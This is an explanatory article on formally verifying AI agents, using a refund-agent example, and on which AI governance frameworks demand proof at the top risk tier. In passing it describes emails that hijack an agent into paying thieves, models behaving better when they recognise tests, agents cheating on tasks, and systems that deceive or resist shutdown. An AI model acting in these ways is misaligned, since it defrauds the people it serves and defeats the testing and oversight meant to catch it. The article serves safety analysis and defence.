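# Formal verification of AI agents as a safety requirement for the highest risk tier

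## Agents, specifications and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification of what it must and must not do. Makers of chips and railway signalling have used it for decades because faults in their products can be very expensive or kill people, and ordinary testing can miss them. AI agents are newer and harder to verify this way. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives) combined with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Some proposals for governing AI would sort such systems into risk tiers by their capability, autonomy or possible harm, and require a proof of safe behaviour only at the highest tier. The substance of that requirement depends on which part of the agent the proof covers and exactly what it is meant to show.

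### The agent loop

A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines it, directs its own process and its own use of tools: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. One round of the loop runs roughly like this:

1. An ordinary program, the scaffold, puts together a text containing standing instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
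2. The language model reads that text and writes a continuation, which may contain a tool call, for instance a request to look up an order.
3. The scaffold picks the call out of the text, checks whether its rules permit it, and either executes it or refuses.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the text, and the next round begins.

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes a fuller version of this loop and uses the engineers' word "harness" for the scaffold. The tools are the services the scaffold can call for the model, such as a database, a mail system or a payment service. The environment is everything those tools can read or change. Memory is fragile. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the scaffold deletes old tool results and has a model summarise the rest. An approval given in the second round may survive only as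 half a sentence in a summary by the fortieth.

The language model only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into calls, such as one that moves money. Because the scaffold is ordinary software, standard methods of proof can be applied to it.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts. It uses the term "execution trace" for the record of each tool the agent called, the arguments it passed and the result that came back. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same email twice can produce different traces. The claim "this agent never does X" therefore covers every trace the agent could produce, most of which nobody will ever see.

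### Models, specifications and proofs

A formal verification consists of a mathematical model M of the system, a specification S, and a proof that every behaviour of M satisfies S. Logicians write the result as M ⊨ S. Here "model" means a description in logic or code, not the language model, which may be one of the things M describes. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If a program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A program has a property if every sequence it can produce belongs to that set.

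Testing, by contrast, samples behaviours. If a company sends its agent 100,000 trial emails and sees no bad payment, it has learnt about those traces and can estimate how often similar emails would lead to a bad payment. It has learnt much less about how the agent would respond to an email that a thief writes to get around whatever the trials covered. A proof covers all cases, including that one, as long as M describes the real system correctly.

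Model checking is the most automatic way to get such a proof. A program takes a description of the system's states and the possible steps between them, explores all of them, and either finds no violation of S or prints a path that leads to one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to language models playing small games. In one game, the player crosses a frozen lake of sixteen squares, four of them holes, and slips sideways about two times in three. The tool queries the language model for a move in every square the player can reach, adds the odds of slipping, and computes exact probabilities, such as the chance of reaching the goal. This works for sixteen squares, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of a plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026),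 a survey of 38 studies, reports that current verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

In theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes a proof, and a small trusted program checks each step. One such program is the kernel of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The method works even for systems with infinitely many states, which no program could list one by one. The proof usually relies on an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Proving an invariant by induction means showing that the condition holds at the start and that no step the system takes can break it.

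An SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories) answers a narrower question: do any values make a given formula over numbers, strings and similar data true? To prove that a payment check never lets a large unapproved payment through, one asks the solver for a counterexample:

check allows the call ∧ amount > 1,000 ∧ no approval

The property is proved if the solver establishes that no values fit. Soteria does this with Dafny, a verifier that passes such formulas to a solver. For each tool call in a plan, Dafny must prove Σ ∧ g ⇒ P, where Σ is everything known at that point in the plan, g is the condition for taking the branch that contains the call, and P is the condition the tool's inputs must meet.

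Runtime checking covers only the run in progress. Koohestani (2025) concedes in *AgentGuard* that it cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. A checker that can block calls does better than one that only monitors them. Soteria's monitor adds each call the language model proposes to the trace so far, and refuses the call if the extended trace would violate a specification. No forbidden call gets through if the monitor is correct and every call passes through it. Both conditions are claims about ordinary software, so one can try to prove them in advance.

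### Safety and liveness

The kind of proof needed depends on the kind of property. A safety property rules out some bad thing. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, an execution that violates a safety property does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can make the execution satisfy the property. A finite trace is therefore enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually. Every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies the property, so no finite trace can show a violation.

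Safety proofs rest on invariants, while liveness proofs need a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of customers ahead in a queue. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The shop eventually pays" is liveness, but "the shop pays within 14 days" is safety, because a failure is visible in the record on day 15.

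### The refund agent

Take a shop whose agent reads customers' emails and pays refunds through a tool, pay(amount, account). The shop wants five rules to hold:

- R1: no payment above 1,000 without a recorded approval.
- R2: at most 10,000 paid per day.
- R3: the account number comes from company records and never from an email.
- R4: every approved refund is eventually paid.
- R5: refunds go only to customers who deserve them.

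R1 is a safety property that can be written as a short formula: for every call to pay with an amount above 1,000, the trace contains an earlier approval for the same amount and the same account. Soteria's rules for an airline agent have the same form. So does an example in *Temporal policies*, Amazon Web Services documentation for rules that depend on what an agent has already done. The example permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares was given within the previous hour. Read literally, that rule lets one approval cover two identical sales. R1 has a similar gap, since an agent could split a refund of 1,800 into two payments of 900 and need no approval. The shop can decide whether that is acceptable, but a proof will cover only the formula as written.

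Translation errors can be even smaller. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which introduces the company's language for access rules, uses a refund tool as its example. In a version from April 2026, the English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts below 500. This error is on the cautious side, since it denies a customer a refund of exactly $500. A proof that the software enforces the code would still succeed.

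R2 is also a safety property, and its natural invariant is that the running total of today's payments never exceeds 10,000. The hard part is defining what counts as paid. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example with a cap of 5,000 and three simultaneous transfers of 2,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. AWS's system also starts each session with an empty history, so a daily limit across sessions needs a counter kept somewhere else.

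R3 concerns where a value came from. He et al. use a predicate for this kind of rule to require that a refund amount depend on the output of an earlier reservation lookup. AWS gives an example that permits a transfer only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned. A single trace is enough to check either rule. But suppose an email asks the agent to send the refund for order 88 to customer 4417, and the agent looks up that customer's account. The number came from company records, but the email determined whose account the agent looked up. To exclude this, the shop needs a stronger statement that compares two traces. If the order stays the same and only the wording of the email changes, the account must stay the same too. Computer scientists call a statement about several traces a hyperproperty. It falls outside the division into safety and liveness, which applies to properties of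 single traces.

R4 is a liveness property of the type Alpern and Schneider call leads-to, because it requires every approval to lead eventually to a payment. A component that can only refuse calls cannot ensure this. It could satisfy R1, R2 and R3 by refusing every call, but then nobody would be paid. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without breaking a rule. According to InfoQ, Dogwood, the language AWS's customers use to write rules about sequences of calls, does not yet support liveness properties but has them on its roadmap. R4 also conflicts with R2. If a manager approves a refund of 12,000, R4 requires the shop to pay it eventually, but R2 forbids paying it all on any single day, so one of the rules has to give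 way or allow instalments. Writing rules formally is a good way to find such conflicts before they affect a customer.

Unlike the rest, R5 depends on a fact that never enters the trace. Two customers might send the same email with the same photograph of a broken vase, when one vase broke in the post and the other customer dropped hers. The agent reads the same text, makes the same lookups and produces the same trace both times, so any formula over traces, in any logic, must give the same verdict on both refunds.

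The shop can replace R5 with three conditions: the order exists, the complaint came within 30 days, and the customer has made fewer than three claims this year. Each is a decent safety property, but a proof covers only these conditions, and no proof can settle whether they capture "deserve". Alpern and Schneider conceded the same about their own definitions, calling it naive to hope for a proof of their correctness, since "good" and "bad" things are not well-defined concepts. Dantas and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because checking a specification formally against what people meant by it would already require a correct formalisation of what they meant. In practice people check by reading. The Soteria team had a language model draft the specifications, then went through the written policy clause by clause to confirm that each rule on actions that change a record had a formal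 counterpart, provided the rule could be enforced from the trace of tool calls, a condition R5 would not have met.

### What "the agent is verified" can mean

The most modest claim is about the policy gate, a component outside the language model that allows or blocks each tool call by fixed rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial one, which intercepts calls at a boundary outside the agent's own code. AWS says the approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. For R1 they plainly are, because the policy is a few lines of logic and the language model is billions of learned numbers. A proof for the gate holds whatever the language model proposes, even if a thief's email has taken control of the model, but it does not cover calls that reach the bank by another route. Rules that are easy to enforce can also be hard to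 analyse. InfoQ reports that AWS's automated analysis works for rules about one request at a time but not for rules about an agent's history, which R1 and R2 require.

A claim about the workflow concerns the order of steps. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan for cancelling a flight omits the required check on whether the passenger has already flown, and their verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. The verifier examines only the plan, and the language model that carries it out may depart from it, so Soteria also has a monitor. Many agents have no fixed plan to examine, because the model chooses each step as it goes.

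Verifying the language model itself would mean proving, for instance, that no email can make it propose a payment to an account named in that email. Koohestani calls such exhaustive verification computationally infeasible at the size of modern models. The frozen-lake proof covers a language model's choices, but only in a world of sixteen squares, with the randomness fixed and no memory of earlier moves.

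The largest claim is about effects on the world, that the right people get their money and the shop does not lose its own. For this claim, M has to include the bank, the staff who record approvals and the customers who write the emails, as well as the software. Anthropic points out that an agent's behaviour depends on all its layers working together, so a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured scaffold or an overly permissive tool. A verified gate is not enough by itself either. A shop that has proved R1 and R2 for its gate could truthfully advertise a formally verified agent, even though that agent could still pay a fraudster 900 eleven times a day.

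## Which frameworks require proof at the highest tier

Very few frameworks require formal proof at the highest tier. The most explicit requirement is in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a non-binding proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Frameworks written for agents recommend formal proof or rank it above other evidence, but don't require it. AI laws and the large developers' own policies rely on testing, documents and outside review. Two older computer security standards do require proofs at their top level, but those proofs cover a product's design, which is much narrower than everything an agent might do.

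### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The institute's scheme counts how many of three qualities a system has to a high degree. Autonomy means carrying out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, as a self-driving car or a trading bot does. Generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the model was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best. AlphaFold scores one, for intelligence, because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can but does nothing else and does not act on its own. GPT-3 also scores one, for generality. OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, scores two, for generality and intelligence.

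The score gives the risk tier, except that very large amounts of computing put a system in the top tier whatever its score:

- RT0 (strong in none of the three): no requirements.
- RT1 (strong in one): national authorities audit the system before deployment. The audit includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, both with and without access to its internals.
- RT2 (strong in two): the company registers with its national authority before training. Before deployment, authorities must approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level.
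- RT3 (strong in all three): the national authority approves a safety and security plan before training, and deployment requires a formal proof.
- RT4 (more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ a second in use): the institute would prohibit both training and deployment until governments agree to lift the cap.

The required evidence thus goes from qualitative to quantitative to formal. The institute cites American nuclear power as a precedent for the quantitative step. It says a nuclear company must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. It justifies the formal step by arguing that systems that can deceive people and make long-term plans are more dangerous.

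RT3 is the highest tier at which anyone may deploy a system, because RT4 systems are prohibited even with a proof. A company with a flawless proof about a model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ operations would still have to wait for governments to raise the cap. So would the shop with the refund agent if its supplier had trained the language model with that much computation, however simple the agent's job.

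At RT3, the company must submit "formal verification that the system meets required specifications", and the authorities of every country where people could use the system must certify it. The specifications include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that cannot be removed, and robustness to malicious use. The proof is due before deployment, so a company with an approved plan may train the system first. Read literally, the RT3 requirement omits the numerical limit on major harm that applies at RT2.

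The proposal names these properties but does not define them. For the refund agent, a kill switch could mean that the gate executes no call to pay after a manager presses stop, which is a safety property of a small program. It could also mean that no copy of the agent keeps running anywhere, which concerns every computer that could hold a copy. The institute also wants proof that an RT3 system "will never resist being turned off", which covers everything the system might do. A regulator might be allowed to ask for that proof even if no one could produce it.

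It is also unclear which systems belong in RT3. The institute put o3 in RT2 because it lacked autonomy, but much of an agent's autonomy comes from the scaffold. A company could move the same language model from RT2 to RT3 by writing some ordinary software around it. The refund agent is harder to place. It is autonomous, because it acts over many steps and moves money without a person involved. The language model inside it is general and may well match experts at some tasks, but the shop uses it for a single job. If the tier depends on the model's qualities, the count is three and a proof is required, but if it depends on the refund service's qualities, the count might be one or two, and an audit or a risk estimate would be enough.

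### Where the requirement came from

An earlier version appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published just before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. The document has four levels, ASL-1 to ASL-4, and takes its descriptions of the lower three from Anthropic's 2023 policy. ASL-4 covers systems that could enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs every economically valuable mental task as well as a human expert. The deployment requirement for these systems is headed "Provable safety".

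In the 2023 version, the proof had to show that "the model" meets its specifications, while in the 2025 version it had to show this of "the system". The newer wording leaves more room for proofs about the scaffold and the gate, although the institute does not say that such proofs would be enough. The 2025 version also dropped alignment with human values from the list of properties to prove. That property raises the same difficulty as the shop's rule R5, that refunds go only to customers who deserve them. In 2023 a new international agency was to certify systems, with the UN Security Council approving ASL-4 systems until the agency existed, but the 2025 version gave certification to national authorities.

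The treatment of very large models became stricter between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, a system trained with at least 10²⁷ operations was placed in ASL-4, where a proof could make deployment possible. In 2025, a system trained with more than 10²⁷ operations was placed in RT4, where only an international agreement could make deployment possible.

The demand for formal proof was unusual even among strict proposals. The institute's 2023 scorecard compares 17 plans for AI governance, from a call to shut down advanced AI to a manifesto against regulation. Only four of them, including the institute's own, set numerical limits on risk. Formal proof is not among the scorecard's twelve columns of possible requirements.

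*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), published a month after the 2025 standards, proposes nearly the same tiers but does not require proof. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the institute but wrote in a personal capacity. For RT-3, he asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The case must guarantee that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels and must cover the familiar specifications, which still include alignment with human values. Aguirre defines a guarantee as "a number characterizing the probability of something happening", together with a reason to believe the number. Either a formal proof or good statistics could provide that reason.

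Proof has a role elsewhere in Aguirre's plan. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one showed they were at fault. A developer could avoid this liability with a provably safe system, or with a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. An international agency could also raise the cap on computing once guarantees reached, for example, "the level of provable safety". Aguirre calls formal proof of AI "a very ambitious program", feasible now for quite short programs and simple properties. His definition of autonomy includes systems that "can easily be made to perform" tasks of many steps, so a developer could not keep a model out of the highest tier by leaving the scaffold to the customer.

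The institute's 2026 submission to the US standards agency NIST on agent security, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), does not repeat the RT3 requirement. Mallah recommends assessments whose intensity depends on an agent's autonomy, its authority, the harm it could cause and the setting in which it runs. He also recommends deterministic controls outside the model as the first line of defence, arguing that such a control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". Proofs are easiest to obtain for controls of this kind, such as policy gates, but Mallah does not ask for any.

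### Frameworks written for agents

OSSASAI, an open security standard for agents, has a chapter on formal verification that applies at its top level, L3, and describes formal models as "optional but encouraged". The detailed controls permit formal methods as evidence ("MAY") and recommend that developers rerun the checks whenever they change security-sensitive code, with exceptions for good reason ("SHOULD"). An L3 agent can therefore comply without any proof, provided its developer has a reason.

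The models describe the parts of the scaffold that log users in, keep their sessions apart and control access to tools. Developers write them in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and steps, and a model checker explores them. A sample report in the standard covers 3 users, 5 access tokens and 10 sessions, with 2,341 distinct states, and assumes that the software does one thing at a time. Such a check is good evidence about the design, since many errors show up in small cases, but it doesn't prove that the design is correct for more than three users or for simultaneous requests.

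OSSASAI also recommends keeping deliberately broken models to confirm that the checker still finds their faults. The idea is sound, but the standard's own example does not work because its "broken" login rule is a condition that always holds, so no checker could find a violation.

A scale of evidence comes from Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*:

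- V1: simulation, which gives statistical coverage.
- V2: probabilistic model checking, which bounds the chance of a violation in runs up to a fixed length.
- V3: a runtime monitor, which enforces conditions while the agent works.
- V4: bounded model checking, which gives a proof for runs up to a fixed length.
- V5: theorem proving, which gives a proof for runs of any length.

No class of agent has to reach V5. Tuan and Sanyal let the level depend on the regulatory setting, the agent's autonomy and the consequences of failure, and suggest that organisations start at V1 and take selected safety-critical properties to V2 or V3. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from L0 (the agent only suggests) to L3 (it acts alone and reports afterwards). More autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, but the kind of evidence stays the same. In Tuan and Sanyal's implementation, an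 agent that passes 95% of its scenarios gets the verdict "Approved", so a refund agent could fail 50 scenarios out of 1,000 and still go into service.

Even V1 is hard to do thoroughly. Tuan and Sanyal want the scenarios behind a certificate to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their pilot, language models generated 1,800 scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, and the best of four methods covered 48.3% of the 125 requirements on a checklist.

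The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, classifies agents by autonomy too. The controls it lists for full autonomy do not include formal proof, and it advises against deploying agents at that level.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as grades for audits of AI companies. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. At AAL-4, which offers "very high assurance", several independent teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its buildings without warning and look for deliberate deception. Formal verification appears at AAL-4, but it applies to the auditors' own record-keeping software, which must make tampering evident, and not to the company's AI agents. The level indicates how far one can trust the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that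 the company tested its agent badly.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They judge that AAL-4 is infeasible today and will remain so until at least late 2027.

Specialists in risk tiers have mostly aimed for quantitative estimates of risk. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts at Oxford to sketch a "gold standard" for tiers. They recommend estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, and using carefully constructed scenarios where the estimates are too uncertain. In one illustration, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance. This approach resembles the evidence at RT2, extended to every tier where the estimates are good enough.

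### Laws and developers' policies

The EU AI Act does not require formal verification. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) summarises the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as a documented risk management system, traceable decisions, "appropriate" robustness and monitoring after sale. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluation, adversarial testing and mitigation of systemic risks. The code of practice for complying with these duties mentions techniques for high-assurance quantitative guarantees, but only as one of several possible mitigations.

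*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy, 2026) finds a more basic gap in both the EU Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Neither sets a numerical limit for "acceptable risk" or supplies a technical method for checking that a deployed system stays within that limit. If that is right, European law has not yet reached the equivalent of RT2, let alone RT3. NIST's framework does list "verification and validation" among the things to measure, but verification there means checking against requirements by any suitable method, including tests.

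*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, compares seven instruments, including Article 55, California's SB-53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Under all seven, documented risk management, testing, incident reports and conformity assessments count as evidence of safety. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required a kill switch and a safety determination by a third party, but SB-53 dropped both.

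Legislators would find little scientific support for requiring proof now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research on proving that AI-written code, scaffolds and containment measures meet precise specifications. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do not appear to require formal verification at any level of their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that have published such policies. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the trust that oversees the company can request external reviews and must approve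 the reviewers. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on reports about capabilities and safeguards that an internal group reviews, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on safety cases.

Companies are also moving away from fixed conditions in these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The institute is a party to this argument, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that its reviewers include prominent researchers who share its concerns. Still, companies that have loosened their promises to pause seem unlikely to voluntarily adopt a condition that could keep a finished product off the market indefinitely.

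### Older standards with formal top levels

Tiered standards that mention proof are decades older than AI agents. They differ in how strict they are about it and in what the developer has to prove.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, graded the security of computer systems from D up to A1, "Verified Design". A1 required a formal model of the system's security policy, "proven consistent with its axioms", and a formal specification of the trusted computing base, the part of the system that enforces the policy. Developers had to use "a combination of formal and informal techniques" to show that the specification agreed with the model. Proof was compulsory for the policy and design but not for the source code, which developers could check against the specification by a "manual or other mapping".

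The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has seven levels. The highest, EAL7, is titled "formally verified design and tested". The developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, formal descriptions of the product's interfaces and high-level design, and a proof that these descriptions correspond. Testing is still required. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality", which might include a policy gate but not a general-purpose agent.

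IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, covers systems such as emergency shutdowns in factories. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the highest, a function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The software tables mark formal methods and formal proof as "highly recommended" at SIL 4 and "recommended" at SIL 2 and 3. "Highly recommended" is weaker than "required", because a developer may omit the technique if the safety assessor accepts the reasons. The same tables mark the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

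In aviation, formal proof is optional even at the highest tier. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires very thorough testing at Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its supplement DO-333 specifies when formal analysis can count as evidence for objectives that developers would otherwise meet by review or testing. Formal analysis can replace some tests, but certain tests on the real hardware are still required.

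All four standards cover programs whose intended behaviour engineers can specify in advance. The developer of an EAL7 product, for example, knows what every interface should do. RT3 would apply to systems chosen because they take on tasks nobody trained them for, which makes the specification much harder to write. Tuan and Sanyal observe that enterprise agents do not yet have a counterpart to the aviation and automotive standards.

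| Framework and top level | Status of formal proof | Object of the proof or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023, ASL-4 | Required (proposal) | The model, including its alignment with human values |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025, RT3 | Required (proposal); RT4 prohibited | The system, against specifications still to be written |
| Aguirre, RT-3 | Not required | Safety case with bounded risk; RT-4 prohibited |
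| OSSASAI, L3 | Encouraged | Small models of login, sessions and tool access |
| Tuan and Sanyal, V5 | Highest grade of evidence, compulsory for no agent | Chosen properties of an agent |
| Cloud Security Alliance, full autonomy | Not among the listed controls | Other controls; advice against deployment |
| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-4 | Required for audit tools only | Record-keeping software |
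| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not required | Risk management, evaluation and testing |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Apparently not required | Risk reports, reviews and safety cases |
| Orange Book, A1 | Required | Security policy and design |
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Required | Security policy, interfaces and high-level design |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Highly recommended | Safety-related software |
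| DO-178C, Level A, with DO-333 | Accepted as evidence | Aircraft software |

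## Why testing is accepted at lower tiers and proof demanded at the top

Testing can show that an agent rarely fails, but the rarer the failures have to be, the more tests it takes. A shop that can tolerate a few bad refunds a year may need to test its refund agent on only a few thousand emails. If a failure could kill many people, testing might take billions of trials, and they would have to resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. This is the statistical case for accepting tests at the lower tiers and demanding proof at the top.

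The Future of Life Institute gives a different reason for its RT3 requirement, the danger from systems that can deceive people and that by default try to keep themselves running and acquire resources. The two reasons are connected, because such systems may also be able to deceive their testers.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers do see n clean runs, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

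(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

If the shop sends its refund agent 100,000 trial emails and sees no bad payment, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. With 1,000 real emails a day, a rate that high would mean about 11 bad payments a year. At 1,000 each, the shop would lose about 11,000 a year, which it may well accept to avoid paying people to read the emails.

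The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the harm a failure would cause. If a failure costs H and the operator will accept an average loss of L per run, the probability of failure p must be below L/H, and showing this takes about 3H/L clean runs. A shop that accepts an average loss of 0.50 per email needs 6,000 clean runs if a bad payment costs 1,000. If a failure cost a billion, the same tolerance would require 6 billion clean runs.

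These figures apply only if testers see no failures. After a single failure, they need about 4.7 million runs, rather than 3 million, to rule out a rate of one in a million. Repairing the fault changes the agent, so strictly speaking they should then start counting again. The figures also apply only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need twice as many runs, and for a rule like R5 (refunds go only to customers who deserve them) they might notice far fewer than half.

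The institute's nuclear comparison uses a yearly limit, equivalent to one meltdown in a million years. To meet the same limit, an agent that handles 365,000 emails a year would have to fail on fewer than about 3 emails in a trillion, and showing that would take about 1.1 trillion runs without a failure. Testing a reactor against the limit this way would take about 3 million years, so nuclear companies instead estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and then model how those failures could combine to cause a meltdown. It is hard to do the same for an agent, because a language model does not have separate components whose failure rates can be measured.

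### What engineers concluded in 1993

Makers of aircraft software faced this problem before AI agents existed. Aviation regulators want software or equipment failures that could bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for a rate that low would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates statistically.

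They looked at two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs already found and fixed, but at such low failure rates these models also need far too much testing. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and compare the outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But at these rates, showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as the original claim. When Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

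The same problem arises if the shop has a second language model check the payments the first one proposes. The shop cannot multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both models err, because if both were trained on much the same text, an email that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with an opinion about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with no particular opinion and then sees T hours without a failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To be 99.9% sure of a failure-free year, one would first need to see 999 of them. A more favourable starting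 opinion would shorten the test, but then most of the confidence would come from the opinion. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining test results with evidence about the design and the quality of the engineering would help, but not enough.

Aviation regulators use an alternative to proof. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, relies on disciplined development and testing instead of assigning failure rates to software. This approach works partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. Developers could build an agent's scaffold this way, but the billions of learned numbers inside a language model do not correspond to written requirements.

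### Why test results say less about agents

Testers of agents have an advantage over testers of aircraft because they can run many copies at once. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. At a dollar an hour, the test would cost 3 billion dollars, less than the price of the largest data centres. Three million short runs at ten cents each would cost only 300,000 dollars. Sample size is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in 1993, at least for a rich company with a short task to test.

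Testers need millions of runs only for an agent that almost never fails. If an agent cheats on its tasks in 0.8% of runs, its cheating rate is 8,000 times higher than one in a million. Testers should then see a case about once in 125 runs, and a few hundred runs would usually be enough to reveal the problem.

The assumptions behind the 3/n rule are a bigger problem than the number of runs. The rule assumes that runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations the agent will meet in use. A shop that tests its agent in March will get different emails in December, and different ones again if it starts selling medicines. Its supplier may also replace the language model, and the old test results then describe a system the shop no longer uses. Real runs can also affect one another, since an agent with a memory may carry a false note about a customer from one email into many later ones.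 If thousands of shops rent the same model, a trick that works on one shop may work on hundreds of others the same day.

Attackers make matters worse because they choose the inputs. Suppose one email in 10 million would trick the agent into paying a thief. A test with 100,000 random emails would miss the problem 99% of the time, and the shop could correctly report a very low failure rate for random emails. But a thief can privately test variations of an email on the same model, find one that works and send it a hundred times. The shop therefore needs to know whether any such email exists, however rare. A proof that the gate blocks every payment above 1,000 without an approval, whatever the email says, shows that no email can cause a violation of rule R1. Testers can also attack the agent themselves, and each successful attack shows a weakness to fix. Failing to find one is weaker evidence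 of safety, because the next thief may be cleverer.

Recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

These weaknesses grow with an agent's abilities, which supports requiring stricter evidence at the top tier. But they also exist at lower tiers. A thief has reason to attack any agent that can pay out money, including a simple one whose tier requires only an audit.

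### The cost of proof until recently

The other reason to reserve proofs for the top tier is that they have traditionally taken a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a day's work for each line of code.

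The developers of CompCert, a compiler, proved that it correctly translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. Even in Dafny, where an SMT solver automates much of the proving, users often still have to add hints, such as loop invariants, and most software developers have never learnt the logic these hints require.

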